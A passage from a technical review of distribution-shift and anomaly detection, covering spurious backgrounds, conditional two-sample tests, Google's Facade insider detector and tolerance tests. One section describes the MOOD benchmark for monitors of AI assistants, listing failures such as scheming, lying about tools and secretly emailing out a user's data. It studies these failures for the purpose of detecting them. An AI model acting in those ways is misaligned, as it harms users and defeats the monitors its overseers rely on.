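| Other scenes (LSUN) | 23 | 43 | 53 |
| House numbers | 15 | 26 | 44 |

The classifier labelled 94% of the water scenes as water birds, so it clearly relied on the background. The increase in the top row is less certain, because results varied by 12 or 13 points between training runs. A test with coloured digits gives clearer evidence. The classifier learned zeros and ones, each with two usual background colours. When 50% of the zeros and ones were on their usual colours, the detector accepted 5% of other digits on those colours. This rose to 14% when the share was 70%, and to 30% when it was 90%.

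The contrast was largest for Mahalanobis distance. With 70% of the birds on their usual backgrounds, it wrongly accepted 69% of the land and water scenes but only 0.8% of the images with unfamiliar surroundings. Testing it only on unfamiliar surroundings would have made it look almost perfect.

Training for invariance made little difference here. Ming and colleagues tried five such methods on the bird images, and the share of land and water scenes accepted fell from 74% to 71% at best. They also tested a classifier trained to recognise grey hair in photographs of faces, where most grey-haired people in the training data were men. The share of bald men accepted fell from 71% to 69% at best. Both changes were within the variation between runs.

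They explain why such training can fail. Suppose a classifier uses two measurements of the background. For water birds, these average 1 and 3 in one environment, and 3 and 1 in another. For land birds, the averages are the negatives of these. Neither measurement is stable across environments, but their sum averages 4 for water birds and −4 for land birds in both. A classifier trained to use stable signals can therefore rely on this sum, although it comes entirely from the background. In a third environment, where the water-bird averages are −1 and −1, the sum averages −2, which wrongly indicates a land bird.

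In general, Ming and colleagues prove that a combination $\mathbf p$ of the environmental features exists with

$$\frac{\mathbf p^\top\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}=\beta\quad\text{for every training environment }e$$

whenever there are no more environments than environmental features, provided that the environments' averages are linearly independent. Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the mean and variance of those features in environment $e$, and $\beta$ is a constant. An image has a great many environmental features, so a few hospitals or cameras won't rule out every shortcut of this kind.

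### Giving rare combinations their own reference point

A detector can also correct for familiar surroundings without environment labels. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani et al., 2025) starts with a pretrained network and averages its features over each class to get a "prototype", a typical example of that class. If most water birds in the reference data appear on water, their prototype also represents water. An empty lake may then be close to the prototype, while a duck on grass may be far from it.

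The method, called SPROD, next assigns every reference image to the nearest prototype and looks for images assigned to the wrong class. A duck on grass may be closer to the land-bird prototype, which suggests that it shares a background with land birds. SPROD gives such images their own prototype, separate from the one for correctly classified water birds. It then moves each water-bird image to whichever water-bird prototype is closer and recalculates the averages. A new image's score is its distance from the nearest prototype of any class, so a duck on grass can now count as familiar.

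Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other detectors on five collections of unfamiliar images with familiar surroundings. The table shows AUC × 100 for SPROD and two distance-based detectors.

| Reference data | SPROD | Nearest reference images | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land and water | 98.8 | 98.6 | 90.2 |
| Faces, by hair colour | 61.6 | 54.5 | 57.8 |
| Urban and country cars | 97.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
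| 24 kinds of animal | 82.1 | 79.7 | 62.9 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 85.3 | 77.4 | 58.4 |
| Average | 85.0 | 80.3 | 72.2 |

SPROD had the highest AUC on all five, although another detector came within 0.2 points on three of them. It still did poorly on faces, where a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar faces also accepted 94% of the bald men it was supposed to flag.

Training the network further on the bird photographs generally made detection worse, so a builder with a good general-purpose network should test it unchanged before adapting it.

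These results don't establish how often SPROD flags familiar objects in rare surroundings, so a builder would need to measure the false-alarm rate separately on cases such as ducks on grass.

### What these methods need and what they discard

SPROD needs a class label for each reference image, and Carvalho and colleagues' penalty needs an environment label for each record. Dates make good environment labels because most systems already record them. A builder can group the training records by month without giving the detector the month as an input. Other environments are harder to label. *CausalTAD* (2024), which detects abnormal vehicle routes, notes that such labels are difficult to obtain for its data.

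The number of environments grows quickly when several features vary. With 12 months and 5 form versions, there are 60 environments and 1,770 pairs to compare, and some environments may contain only a handful of records. Carvalho and colleagues describe extending the method to several kinds of shift as an open problem.

None of these methods can guarantee invariance to a context that never varied in training. If every reference record has the same software version, there is only one environment and no pair to compare, so the penalty is always zero. Similarly, SPROD can't create a prototype for ducks on grass if no reference images show them. Collecting more records from the same environments doesn't help either. Gao and colleagues show in a simple linear model that even unlimited data from a few environments leave the irrelevant features correlated with the useful ones. The builder needs data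 from more environments, or enough knowledge of the irrelevant features to delete or randomise them.

Removing a feature can also discard evidence of an attack. Carvalho and colleagues point out that invariance prevents a thief from avoiding detection by moving a fraudulent transfer to noon. But as in the earlier login example, an unusual hour can be strong evidence of theft, and a detector that ignores the hour can't use it. If a customer who has only ever made transfers at lunchtime makes one at three in the morning, the detector will treat it like any other transfer.

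## Comparing new data only with reference data from the same context

Conditioning on context means comparing new data only with reference data from similar contexts. For example, the owner of the wildlife camera can compare tonight's photographs with earlier photographs taken at night, so that darkness doesn't cause an alarm. The detector still takes the hour into account, so it will flag an owl photographed at noon.

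Matching the reference data to the new data is easy when a whole batch comes from one context, because the builder can set aside the daytime reference photographs. It is harder when a batch mixes contexts. If 70% of the new photographs come from dusk and 30% from night, the builder needs reference data with the same mixture. Some contexts, such as temperature, don't divide into clear groups. Cobb and Van Looveren developed a batch test for the general case that allows the mixture of contexts to change and flags only changes that don't come from the mixture.

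### How the test works

The builder first chooses a statistic $S$ to monitor and a context $C$ that may change. $S$ is often the input itself, or the features a network computes from it. $C$ could be the time, the weather or the model's own predictions. The null hypothesis is that $S$ has the same distribution in the reference data and the new data once the context is fixed:

$$h_0:\;P(S_{\text{ref}}\mid C=c)=P(S_{\text{new}}\mid C=c)\quad\text{for almost every context } c \text{ in the new data}$$

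The alternative hypothesis is that the two distributions differ in contexts that make up a non-negligible share of the new data. Contexts that appear only in the reference data don't count, so a batch of night photographs can't trigger an alarm just because it has no daytime ones.

Next comes a measure of the gap at a single context $c$. The test uses a kernel $k(s,s')$, a function that is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The gap is a weighted version of the maximum mean discrepancy:

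$$\hat U(c)=\sum_{i,j}a_i a_j\,k(s_i,s_j)+\sum_{i,j}b_i b_j\,k(s'_i,s'_j)-2\sum_{i,j}a_i b_j\,k(s_i,s'_j)$$

The $s_i$ are reference items and the $s'_j$ are new ones. Their weights, $a_i$ and $b_j$, depend on $c$ and are large only for items from contexts similar to $c$. For a photograph taken at midnight, daytime photographs get almost no weight. The weights also keep a context from counting for more just because the camera took many pictures in it.

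The test statistic averages this gap over $n_h$ contexts $\tilde c_i$ from the new data:

$$\hat t=\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_h}\hat U(\tilde c_i)$$

Cobb and Van Looveren set aside a quarter of the new data to supply these contexts, because using the same records both to estimate the gap and to average it would bias the result. When they also averaged over the reference contexts, the test's false-alarm rates were badly wrong.

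To turn $\hat t$ into a p-value, the test needs to know how large it would be if nothing but the context had changed. An ordinary permutation test would shuffle all the records together, which would spread the night photographs evenly over both sets and destroy the very difference the builder wants to allow. The solution comes from medical statistics. Patients who receive a drug may be older than those who don't, so researchers estimate each patient's chance of receiving it given their age. Here the corresponding quantity is the probability that a record with context $c$ is new:

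$$e(c)=\Pr(\text{new}\mid C=c)$$

The whole procedure is as follows.

1. Calculate $\hat t$ from the reference and new records.
2. Train a classifier on the contexts alone to estimate $e(c)$.
3. Give every record a random label, "new" with probability $e(c)$ and "reference" otherwise.
4. Recalculate the statistic with these labels, and repeat many times (the paper uses 100).
5. Take as the p-value the share of recalculated statistics that exceed $\hat t$, and flag the batch if it is below the chosen level.

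Suppose the camera's reference data contain 500 daytime and 500 night photographs, and a new batch contains 500 night photographs. A daytime photograph then has $e(c)=0$ and always keeps its "reference" label. A night photograph has $e(c)=500/1000=0.5$, so a coin flip decides its label. Every relabelled "new" batch therefore contains only night photographs, like the real one. If the real batch still stands out from the relabelled batches, darkness can't be the reason.

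### A worked example

Cobb and Van Looveren tested this on artificial data for which the right answer is known. In the reference data, the context $C$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $S$ is normal around $C$ with variance 1. The total variance of $S$ is the variance of its mean plus the variance around that mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathrm{Var}(C)+1=1+1=2$$

In the new data, the contexts vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of $S$ falls to $0.25+1=1.25$, although $S$ depends on $C$ exactly as before. An ordinary two-sample test detects only the smaller spread of $S$ and raises an alarm.

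Each test ran 100 times on samples of 1,000 in which only the contexts had changed. A well-calibrated test would produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the largest gap between the cumulative curve of each test's p-values and the straight line that evenly spread p-values would follow. With 100 runs, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.05 to 0.15.

| Standard deviation of $C$ in the new data | Ordinary test | Subsampling | Context-aware test |
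|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no change) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

A gap of 0.96 means that about 96% or more of the runs had p-values of 0.04 or less, so the ordinary test raised a false alarm nearly every time at the usual 0.05 level.

A simple first approach is subsampling, which picks reference records at random so that their contexts match those of the new batch, then runs an ordinary test. In these experiments, its false-alarm rates were roughly right, but it was worse than the context-aware test at finding real changes. In one experiment, the new contexts formed two separate clusters, and the average of $S$ moved by half a standard deviation in one of them. With samples of 512, the context-aware test distinguished changed batches from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.92, against 0.76 for subsampling.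 Subsampling did worse because it still compares every record with every other, including noon photographs with midnight ones, and those comparisons add noise. The gap shrinks with more data (0.98 against 0.96 with samples of 2,048). When both the change and the samples are small, neither method does much better than guessing.

### Using the model's predictions as context

The context can also be a model's output. Cobb and Van Looveren used the predictions of an image classifier, so that a batch could contain more of some classes than usual without causing an alarm. They sorted ImageNet photographs into six broad groups and trained a network to recognise the groups, which it did with 91% to 93% accuracy. In each group, they treated 25 classes as familiar and held back 25 others to represent a real change.

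When a batch contained only photographs that the network assigned to one group, the context-aware test stayed calibrated, with a gap of 0.08. Subsampling failed, with a gap of 0.89, because it has to estimate how common each combination of six probabilities is, which is difficult.

The researchers then replaced the familiar classes in some of the groups with the held-back ones, while the network's overall mix of predictions stayed normal. The table gives the AUC for detecting this change with samples of 512.

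| Groups whose classes changed | Ordinary test | Subsampling | Context-aware test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Although the test ignores some changes, it was more sensitive than the ordinary test when the change affected only one or two groups, because it compared new data only with reference data from the same context. But with samples of 128 and a single changed group, it had no advantage (0.55 against 0.57 for the ordinary test).

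### Why a calendar date breaks the method

It would be natural to give the loan detector's application date to this test as the context and expect the false alarms to stop. They may not, because the method needs reference data at every context found in the new data. Cobb and Van Looveren state this as a condition called weak overlap:

$$0<e(c)<1\quad\text{for almost every context } c \text{ in the new data}$$

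If the reference data end on day 365 and the new batch comes from day 730, no old application has a date like the new ones. A classifier can tell the two sets apart from the date alone, so $e(c)$ is 1 for every new application and 0 for every old one. The random relabelling then gives each record its original label every time, so all the recalculated statistics equal $\hat t$.

The result depends on how the software treats ties. Cobb and Van Looveren's formula counts only statistics greater than $\hat t$. There are none, so the p-value is 0 and the test always raises an alarm. The formula in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026) counts ties, so the p-value would be 1 and the test would never raise an alarm. Neither result gives any information about the applicants. In practice, a fitted classifier usually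 gives probabilities slightly above 0 or slightly below 1. The problem remains but is harder to notice, because the p-value looks ordinary even though it depends on how smooth the classifier is.

A better algorithm can't remove this limit. *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) points out that any claim about a context without observations is an extrapolation, so it needs assumptions about how contexts are related. Some assumptions are necessary even when the contexts overlap. No two photographs share exactly the same time, so the test has to treat 3:01 and 3:02 as comparable. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that when the context is continuous, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate under all circumstances has no power to detect anything, unless we also assume, for example, that the distribution of $S$ changes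 smoothly with the context.

Where the contexts do overlap, the guarantees have improved since 2022. Moskvichev and colleagues prove that their version keeps false alarms at or below the chosen level in samples of any size, as long as $e(c)$ is known and lies strictly between 0 and 1. Their relabelling also keeps the number of "new" records fixed, which they say is necessary for a correct false-alarm rate. In the wildlife example, flipping a separate coin for each of the 1,000 night photographs would typically produce a "new" batch of 470 to 530 instead of exactly 500. A builder rarely knows $e(c)$ exactly, but if the context has only a few values, the builder can simply shuffle the labels separately within each value instead.

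### Recoding the date

A date that has never occurred before can still fall on a Tuesday, in January or at three in the afternoon, and the reference data may contain plenty of those. The builder can therefore replace the date $d$ with a recoded context $g(d)$ that repeats. This assumes that, as long as nothing has gone wrong,

$$P(S\mid \text{date}=d)=P(S\mid C=g(d))$$

so the date matters only through whatever the recoding keeps. The table gives some choices.

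| Recoded context | Reference data needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day | At least several days | Noon in March is like noon in December |
| Day of the week | At least several weeks | A Monday is the same in every season |
| Month | At least a full year | One January is like another |
| Height of the sun | Photographs in every kind of light | Light matters, but the clock and season don't |

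The best recoding follows whatever causes the harmless change. If the wildlife camera's reference photographs all date from summer, a winter batch from five in the afternoon will be much darker than earlier photographs from the same hour, and the test will flag it. But in London, five o'clock on a December afternoon is about as dark as eleven on a June night. The builder can calculate the sun's height from the date and location and use that as the context, and the winter photographs then have summer ones to match. (They may still differ in other ways, such as snow on the ground, which the test could detect.)

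Recoding has to preserve which times are close to each other. If the hour $h$ is stored as a number from 0 to 23, a kernel will treat 23:00 and midnight as far apart. Storing it as the two coordinates $\cos(2\pi h/24)$ and $\sin(2\pi h/24)$ places the hours around a circle, where 23:00 and midnight are neighbours.

If day 0 for the loan detector is 1 January 2025, day 730 is 1 January 2027, and the builder can compare that day's applications with those from January 2025. But one year of reference data includes only one January. If the lender ran a student promotion that month, the reference data will include a high number of young applicants, and the test may flag a later January that has fewer. The builder needs at least two years of data to separate the effect of the season from that of the promotion.

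Recoding also doesn't remove trends. Inflation makes loan amounts in January 2027 higher than in January 2025, so a large enough batch will still trigger an alarm. The builder would have to correct the amounts for inflation or decide that a small change doesn't matter.

### Separating changed inputs from changed answers

The context can also be the whole input $X$, with the correct label $Y$ as the statistic. The test then checks whether $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed, regardless of how much the inputs have changed. It needs correct labels for the new data, which often arrive late, but it can show that an alarm about the inputs may matter little.

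*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) examined fraud records with 376 features over four later periods. Between 54% and 70% of the features had shifted in each period, so a detector that tested them one at a time would have raised an alarm every time. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell old records from new ones. Giving it the fraud labels as well didn't improve it, as it should have if the relation between features and fraud had changed. The fraud model's performance hadn't dropped significantly either.

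The overlap problem limits this test too. If the features alone already tell old records from new ones perfectly, the labels can't improve on that, whatever has happened to fraud. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, makes this precise. Let $Z$ record whether a record is old or new, with equal numbers of each. The information that the input and the answer together give about $Z$ has two parts:

$$I(Z;X,Y)=I(Z;X)+I(Z;Y\mid X)$$

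The term $I(Z;X)$ measures how much the inputs have changed, and $I(Z;Y\mid X)$ measures how much the right answers have changed for given inputs. Their sum can't exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, which is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If the input includes a date, $I(Z;X)$ equals $\ln 2$, so $I(Z;Y\mid X)$ must be zero even if the right answers have changed.

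Oda's monitor avoids this mistake with a third verdict besides "the answers changed" and "only the inputs changed". When $I(Z;X)$ exceeds 90% of its maximum, the monitor reports that the two periods are incomparable and that someone should collect more data or choose new reference data. Oda also tells users to leave out any feature that only increases with time.

In 40 runs on artificial data, the monitor raised no false alarms, missed none of the changes and identified the type of each one correctly. The benchmark is small and comes from a single researcher, and 40 clean runs are compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. The inputs never changed enough to trigger the "incomparable" verdict, so the benchmark doesn't test the part of the monitor most relevant to timestamps.

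### Conditioning on too much

When the builder adds a feature to the context, the detector stops reporting changes in that feature. This is the purpose of the method, but it becomes dangerous when a fault can alter the context. Suppose the builder of the wildlife detector uses the brightness of each image as the context instead of the hour. If dust settles on the lens and halves the brightness, the test compares the dim noon photographs with earlier ones from dusk, which look similar, and may miss the fault. With the hour as context, the test would compare them with earlier noon photographs and detect the fault.

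Using the model's predictions as context carries the same risk. If something knocks the camera sideways so that it photographs an empty patch of grass, the model will report "no animal" in every image. The test may miss this change, because the images may look just like earlier ones with no animal and the test allows any change in how often a prediction occurs. In the extreme case where the context includes $S$ itself, the test can never raise an alarm, because the distribution of $S$ given $S$ never changes.

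Splitting data into too many contexts also leaves too little in each to compare. Hour, weekday and month together have $24\times7\times12=2{,}016$ combinations, so 10,000 reference records provide an average of about five for each. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) notes that conditional tests have particular difficulty when one dataset has many observations and the other has few.

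It is therefore safest to condition on a few circumstances that exist before the input does and that a fault or an attacker can't change. The builder can then monitor the contexts with a separate, simple check. If the camera's clock sticks at three in the morning, for instance, the share of night photographs will jump to 100%. Over-conditioning and other mistakes are also easier to notice when a test shows where it found a difference. Massiani and colleagues' method identifies the contexts in which $S$ has changed, and it also works on data that arrive in sequence and depend on earlier data. Its theoretical thresholds depend on quantities that nobody can observe in practice, so the researchers estimate the thresholds by resampling, without the same guarantee.

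In the earlier login example, the choice of context determines whether the detector can flag a change in login hours. If the context is the hour, the detector compares night logins only with other night logins, so it will accept a rise in their share from 0.5% to 5%, even if stolen passwords caused it. If the context is the person, the detector tests whether the hour is unusual for that person, as it did for the nurse who works nights.

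### Scoring a single action given its context

Google has used a detector of this second kind since 2018 to find employees who misuse their access and outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the detector scores each attempt to open a document, query a table or use an internal website. Unlike the batch tests above, the detector can flag a single event.

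Facade splits each event into an action and a context. The action describes the resource by who has opened it before and how often. The context describes the person, mainly by whom they meet, whose code they review and who shares their manager. One neural network turns the context into a list of numbers, another does the same for the action, and the score is the distance between the two lists.

Google had too few real attacks to learn from, so the researchers made artificial ones by mixing up ordinary events. If Alice opened a design document and Bob opened a sales table, they paired Alice's context with the sales table and Bob's with the design document. The networks learned to give real pairs low scores and mismatched pairs high ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this ranks events by a quantity called lift, with the lowest lift the most suspicious:

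$$\text{lift}(a,c)=\frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)}=\frac{P(a\mid c)}{P(a)}$$

Suppose a specialist document accounts for 1 in 100,000 of all accesses at the company but 1 in 1,000 of those by people in Alice's position. Its lift for her is 100, so the detector treats her access as normal even though hardly anyone opens the document. A popular sales table accounts for 1 in 100 of all accesses but only 1 in 1,000 of those by people in Alice's position. Its lift for her is 0.1, so the detector treats her access to it as more suspicious.

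This also supplies an assumption about the inputs the detector is meant to catch, which Li and colleagues found missing from standard detectors. If we assume that an attacker's actions look like someone else's ordinary work, one divided by the lift equals the fraction they proposed, $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$.

Facade does not use the timestamp as a feature. It uses time only to order past accesses and to look up the person's current colleagues, a list it refreshes daily. A new date therefore does not affect the score, and neither does a change of team once the person's meetings and manager reflect it. Facade also leaves out the first access to any resource because there is no history to compare it with, which is another form of the overlap condition.

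### How many false alarms Facade raises

To test the system, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own work. Investigators identified 980 events from these simulated attacks, and the researchers checked how high Facade ranked them among the company's other events.

The highest-ranked attack event was in the top 0.0003% of events, the paper's best false-alarm rate. Google records about 10 billion events a year, or 27 million a day, so even at that rate analysts would still have to read roughly 80 events a day. The table shows what they would find if they read more.

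| Share of events read | Events read per day | Attack events found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 270 | Four, all from attacks on a hardware product |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 2,700 | Nearly 10% of those on the hardware product, and some from two of the other three targets |

These workloads are too high for continuous use, so Facade also combines each person's events from the past week and ranks people. With ten investigations a day, in a company of more than 100,000 employees, it found three or four of the 15 attackers. The false-alarm rate is very low, but most of the attackers are missed. The calculation also assumes that analysts always recognise an attack when they see one.

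Another step removes harmless changes that affect a whole team. If several people with similar colleagues open similar resources at about the same time, Facade drops those events, on the assumption that an attacker is unlikely to control several accounts. For example, when a new project sends a whole team to an unfamiliar website, those visits raise no alerts. For website requests, this step cut the number of events that analysts had to read to find the first attacks by a factor of more than 20.

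The researchers also tested how well the system works as its training data gets older, using models trained on data that ended 0, 90, 180 or 365 days before the simulated attacks. When analysts read fewer than 1 in 10,000 events, the model with year-old data did about as well as the newest one, despite a year of reorganisations and new projects.

This result has two limits. Only the networks were a year old, while the access histories and lists of colleagues were up to date, so the test shows the value of keeping context current but doesn't show that an old detector can be left alone. The results also depend only on how Facade ranked events. If every score had risen by the same amount over the year, the ranking would be unchanged, but a fixed threshold from the year before would flag far more events.

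Like other methods that condition on context, Facade misses harmful actions that are normal in their context, such as an employee stealing files related to their own job. An attacker can also alter the context somewhat, for instance by arranging meetings with the people whose files they want, although this might attract attention. Facade also relies on users having colleagues, so it doesn't yet work for automated accounts or AI agents.

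### When nobody has recorded the context

Sometimes no field records the relevant context. A heart monitor may not record whether its wearer is standing or running, although a trace that is normal for a runner would be alarming in someone standing still. The detector then has to infer the context from the data.

One way to define context is to cluster the reference data and use each record's probability of belonging to a cluster. Cobb and Van Looveren tried this on artificial data with two overlapping groups whose proportions varied. Their test's false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended rate, with calibration gaps of 0.09 to 0.15, compared with 0.28 to 0.38 for subsampling.

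*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) uses recent history instead. Its detector, AnDri, keeps a library of normal patterns and switches each one on or off according to how often it has occurred lately. It scores new data by its distance from the closest active pattern. For example, summer rainstorms in a Canadian town are rare over a whole year but common for a few weeks. A detector that judges by overall frequency will flag them every summer, while AnDri can reactivate the pattern it learned earlier. In tests on six real datasets, AnDri matched or beat eight other methods, with the largest gains on series of a single measurement that had short, recurring patterns of this kind.

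AnDri can also add previously unseen patterns. This is riskier because a fault that recurs regularly can look like the start of a new kind of normal behaviour, and the data alone may not be enough to tell the two apart.

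## Adding verified harmless examples and allowing a tolerance

When the data can't show whether a new pattern is harmless, a person can judge it. If it is harmless, the builder can add examples of it to the reference data so that the detector stops flagging it. Feng and colleagues tried this with Swahili conversations, and adding 20 examples removed most of the false alarms.

### Twenty conversations in Swahili

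Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests whether monitors catch kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from their training data. Existing guard models are hard to test this way because their training data are so broad that few failures would be new. The researchers therefore trained their own guard model on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, excluding seven kinds of failure.

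The seven test sets contain jailbreaks, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery, attempts to control the user, lies about tools that failed or didn't exist, and secret use of tools. In one example of secret tool use, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant emails out the user's stored data before giving the right answer. The researchers had another language model search a sample of the training data for the same failures. The share of conversations it flagged ranged from 0.3% for flattery to 7.8% for controlling behaviour, but the researchers think most of these flags were mistakes.

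To measure false alarms, they took 500 safe conversations of the familiar kind and machine-translated them into Swahili. They then gave each conversation $x$ a total score, made up of the guard model's score $g(x)$ and the shift detector's score $u(x)$ multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{total}(x)=g(x)+\lambda\,u(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ was the largest value that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. With this formula, a conversation with a low guard score can still cross the threshold if it is unfamiliar enough. The table gives results for monitors built on one language model (Gemma 2 9B), with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The middle column averages over the seven new kinds of failure and the familiar one.

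| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance, with 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Mahalanobis distance helped the guard model catch six percentage points more of the unsafe conversations, but the combined monitor flagged almost everything in Swahili. After the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to its reference data, the false-alarm rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6% and the average recall stayed the same. (An appendix table gives 43.1% instead of 44.8% for this monitor's original recall, so the exact gain from Mahalanobis distance is uncertain.)

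### Why so few examples could be enough

Twenty examples were probably enough because language behaved like the nearly constant fields in the loan example, though the experiment didn't test this. If the familiar conversations are all in English, the network's activations may hardly vary along the direction that separates English from Swahili. Adding a few Swahili examples increases the variance in that direction, so the same shift adds much less to the distance.

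Suppose the reference data contain $N$ familiar examples, and the builder adds $k$ examples that all differ from the familiar average by the same shift. If that shift originally added $D^2$ to the squared distance, then after refitting the detector it adds

$$D_{\text{new}}^2=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,D^2}{1+\alpha D^2}\le\frac{N}{k},\qquad \alpha=\frac{k}{N+k}$$

However large the shift was, it can now add at most $N/k$ to the squared distance. If half of the 85,164 training conversations were safe, adding 20 more would limit the contribution to about 2,100, and a shift that had added 10,000 would now add about 1,800. Feng and colleagues report that distances typically range from 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so an extra 1,800 could leave many Swahili conversations below the threshold.

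A plot of activations from a different, larger guard model gives some indirect support for this explanation. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, which suggests that they varied much less in other directions. However, the plot didn't include a test of language.

The same formula shows that 20 examples won't always be enough. In the loan example, where the form version was nearly constant, 20 new-version records among 10,000 would still leave the version adding 499 to the score, against a threshold of about 38. With 1,000 such records, the version would add 9, and the detector would flag about 9% of harmless new-version applications. Whether the examples are enough depends on their share of the reference data and on how much the score can rise before it crosses the threshold.

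### Harmful conversations in the new language

MOOD has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so the unchanged recall of 44.8% shows only that the detector still catches failures in the benchmark's other test sets. Adding the 20 examples made the detector less likely to flag Swahili, so harmful Swahili conversations probably became harder to catch as well. The guard model's false-alarm rate of 0% doesn't show that it would catch them, because a guard model that couldn't understand Swahili and passed everything would have the same rate. The guard model catches 90.8% of the benchmark's 784 familiar unsafe conversations in the original language, so a useful check would be to translate them into Swahili and see how many it still catches.

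Translated conversations also differ from those that Swahili speakers would write. One of the paper's examples is a knock-knock joke whose punchline depends on "orange" sounding like "aren't", and translating "orange" literally loses the pun. Real users would ask about different subjects and mix languages in one message. A detector that accepts the translations might still flag many real Swahili conversations.

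The final false-alarm rate of 7.6% is still well above the intended 1%. With 500 test conversations, the 95% interval is about 5% to 10%, which doesn't account for how the rate might change with a different 20 examples. Even if the 20 came from the test set, the rate among the other 480 conversations would be at most 7.9%. The result covers only one language, so it doesn't show whether adding Swahili examples would help with Yoruba or whether a service with 50 languages would need 50 sets of examples.

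### Allowing a difference up to a stated size

Adding examples changes what the detector compares new data with. A builder can also change the question that a batch test asks. An ordinary two-sample test checks whether the difference between two distributions is exactly zero. A tolerance test checks whether it exceeds an accepted size $\varepsilon$:

$$H_0:\ d(P_{\text{ref}},P_{\text{new}})\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ d(P_{\text{ref}},P_{\text{new}})>\varepsilon$$

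Here $d$ is some measure of the difference. For a single feature it could be the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations.

Suppose the lender compares the average loan amount in 10,000 old applications with the average in 10,000 new ones, after inflation has raised it by 0.075 standard deviations. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/10{,}000}$, or about 0.014, so the difference is about 5.3 standard errors and an ordinary test gives a p-value of around one in ten million. With a stricter significance level, the test would still reject the new applications once the batches were large enough.

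If the lender accepts gaps of up to 0.1, the test flags the batch only when the measured gap exceeds

$$0.1+1.645\times0.014\approx0.123$$

Inflation of this size then causes an alarm in fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons, while a gap of 0.2 causes an alarm almost every time. Larger batches now reduce false alarms from inflation because they give a more precise estimate of the gap.

Images and text need a measure that covers many features at once. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) develops a tolerance test based on one such measure, the maximum mean discrepancy. The test rescales the discrepancy because the unscaled value can poorly reflect how close two different distributions are.

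A tolerance works only if harmless differences are smaller than harmful ones. Like a higher threshold, a tolerance wide enough to accept the change from day to night would also make the detector miss the wildlife camera's cracked lens. If a detector uses the date, a tolerance would only delay its false alarms.

### A tolerance for photographs

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, measured how much detection a tolerance might cost. Their detector looks for batches of adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give wrong answers. It uses two measurements. One compares how spread out the classifier's features are in the reference images and the new ones:

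$$V=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),f(x'))\big],\qquad \mathrm{VD}=\left(V_{\text{ref}}-V_{\text{new}}\right)^2$$

The function $\ell$ measures how similar the features $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ of two images are, so $V$ is larger when the images in a batch have less in common. The other measurement adds random noise to each image many times and compares how its features respond, because the features of altered images tend to respond less steadily.

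The researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of unaltered photographs for the same task, as the harmless change. To create a harmful change, they altered each colour value in CIFAR-10 images by at most 4 of the 255 steps. They drew 30 reference sets of 100 images and compared each with 100 batches of 50.

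| Measurement | CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged by the ordinary test | Attacked batches caught by the ordinary test | Attacked batches caught when only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |
| Response to noise | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |

The ordinary test flagged more CIFAR-10.1 batches than the 5% expected by chance. Raising the threshold until the test flagged only 1% of these batches lowered the detection rate by less than half a percentage point. These figures are for the two measurements separately. Zhou and colleagues leave a tolerance test with formal guarantees for later work.

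This was an easy case for a tolerance. The harmless change was small enough that the ordinary test missed it more than 90% of the time, and every image in the harmful batches was adversarial. Real batches may contain only a few adversarial images. In another experiment, with a stronger attack and no tolerance, the combined detector flagged 65% of batches of 50 when 10% of the images were adversarial, but only 15% when 5% were. With 1% adversarial images, it flagged 6.7% of batches of 1,000, hardly more than chance. A tolerance would make such attacks even harder to detect.

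CIFAR-10.1 also counts as harmless here only because nobody altered its images to cause misclassifications. Before ignoring such a change, a builder should check that the model is still accurate on the new images, because the test measures only features.

### Updating as the world changes

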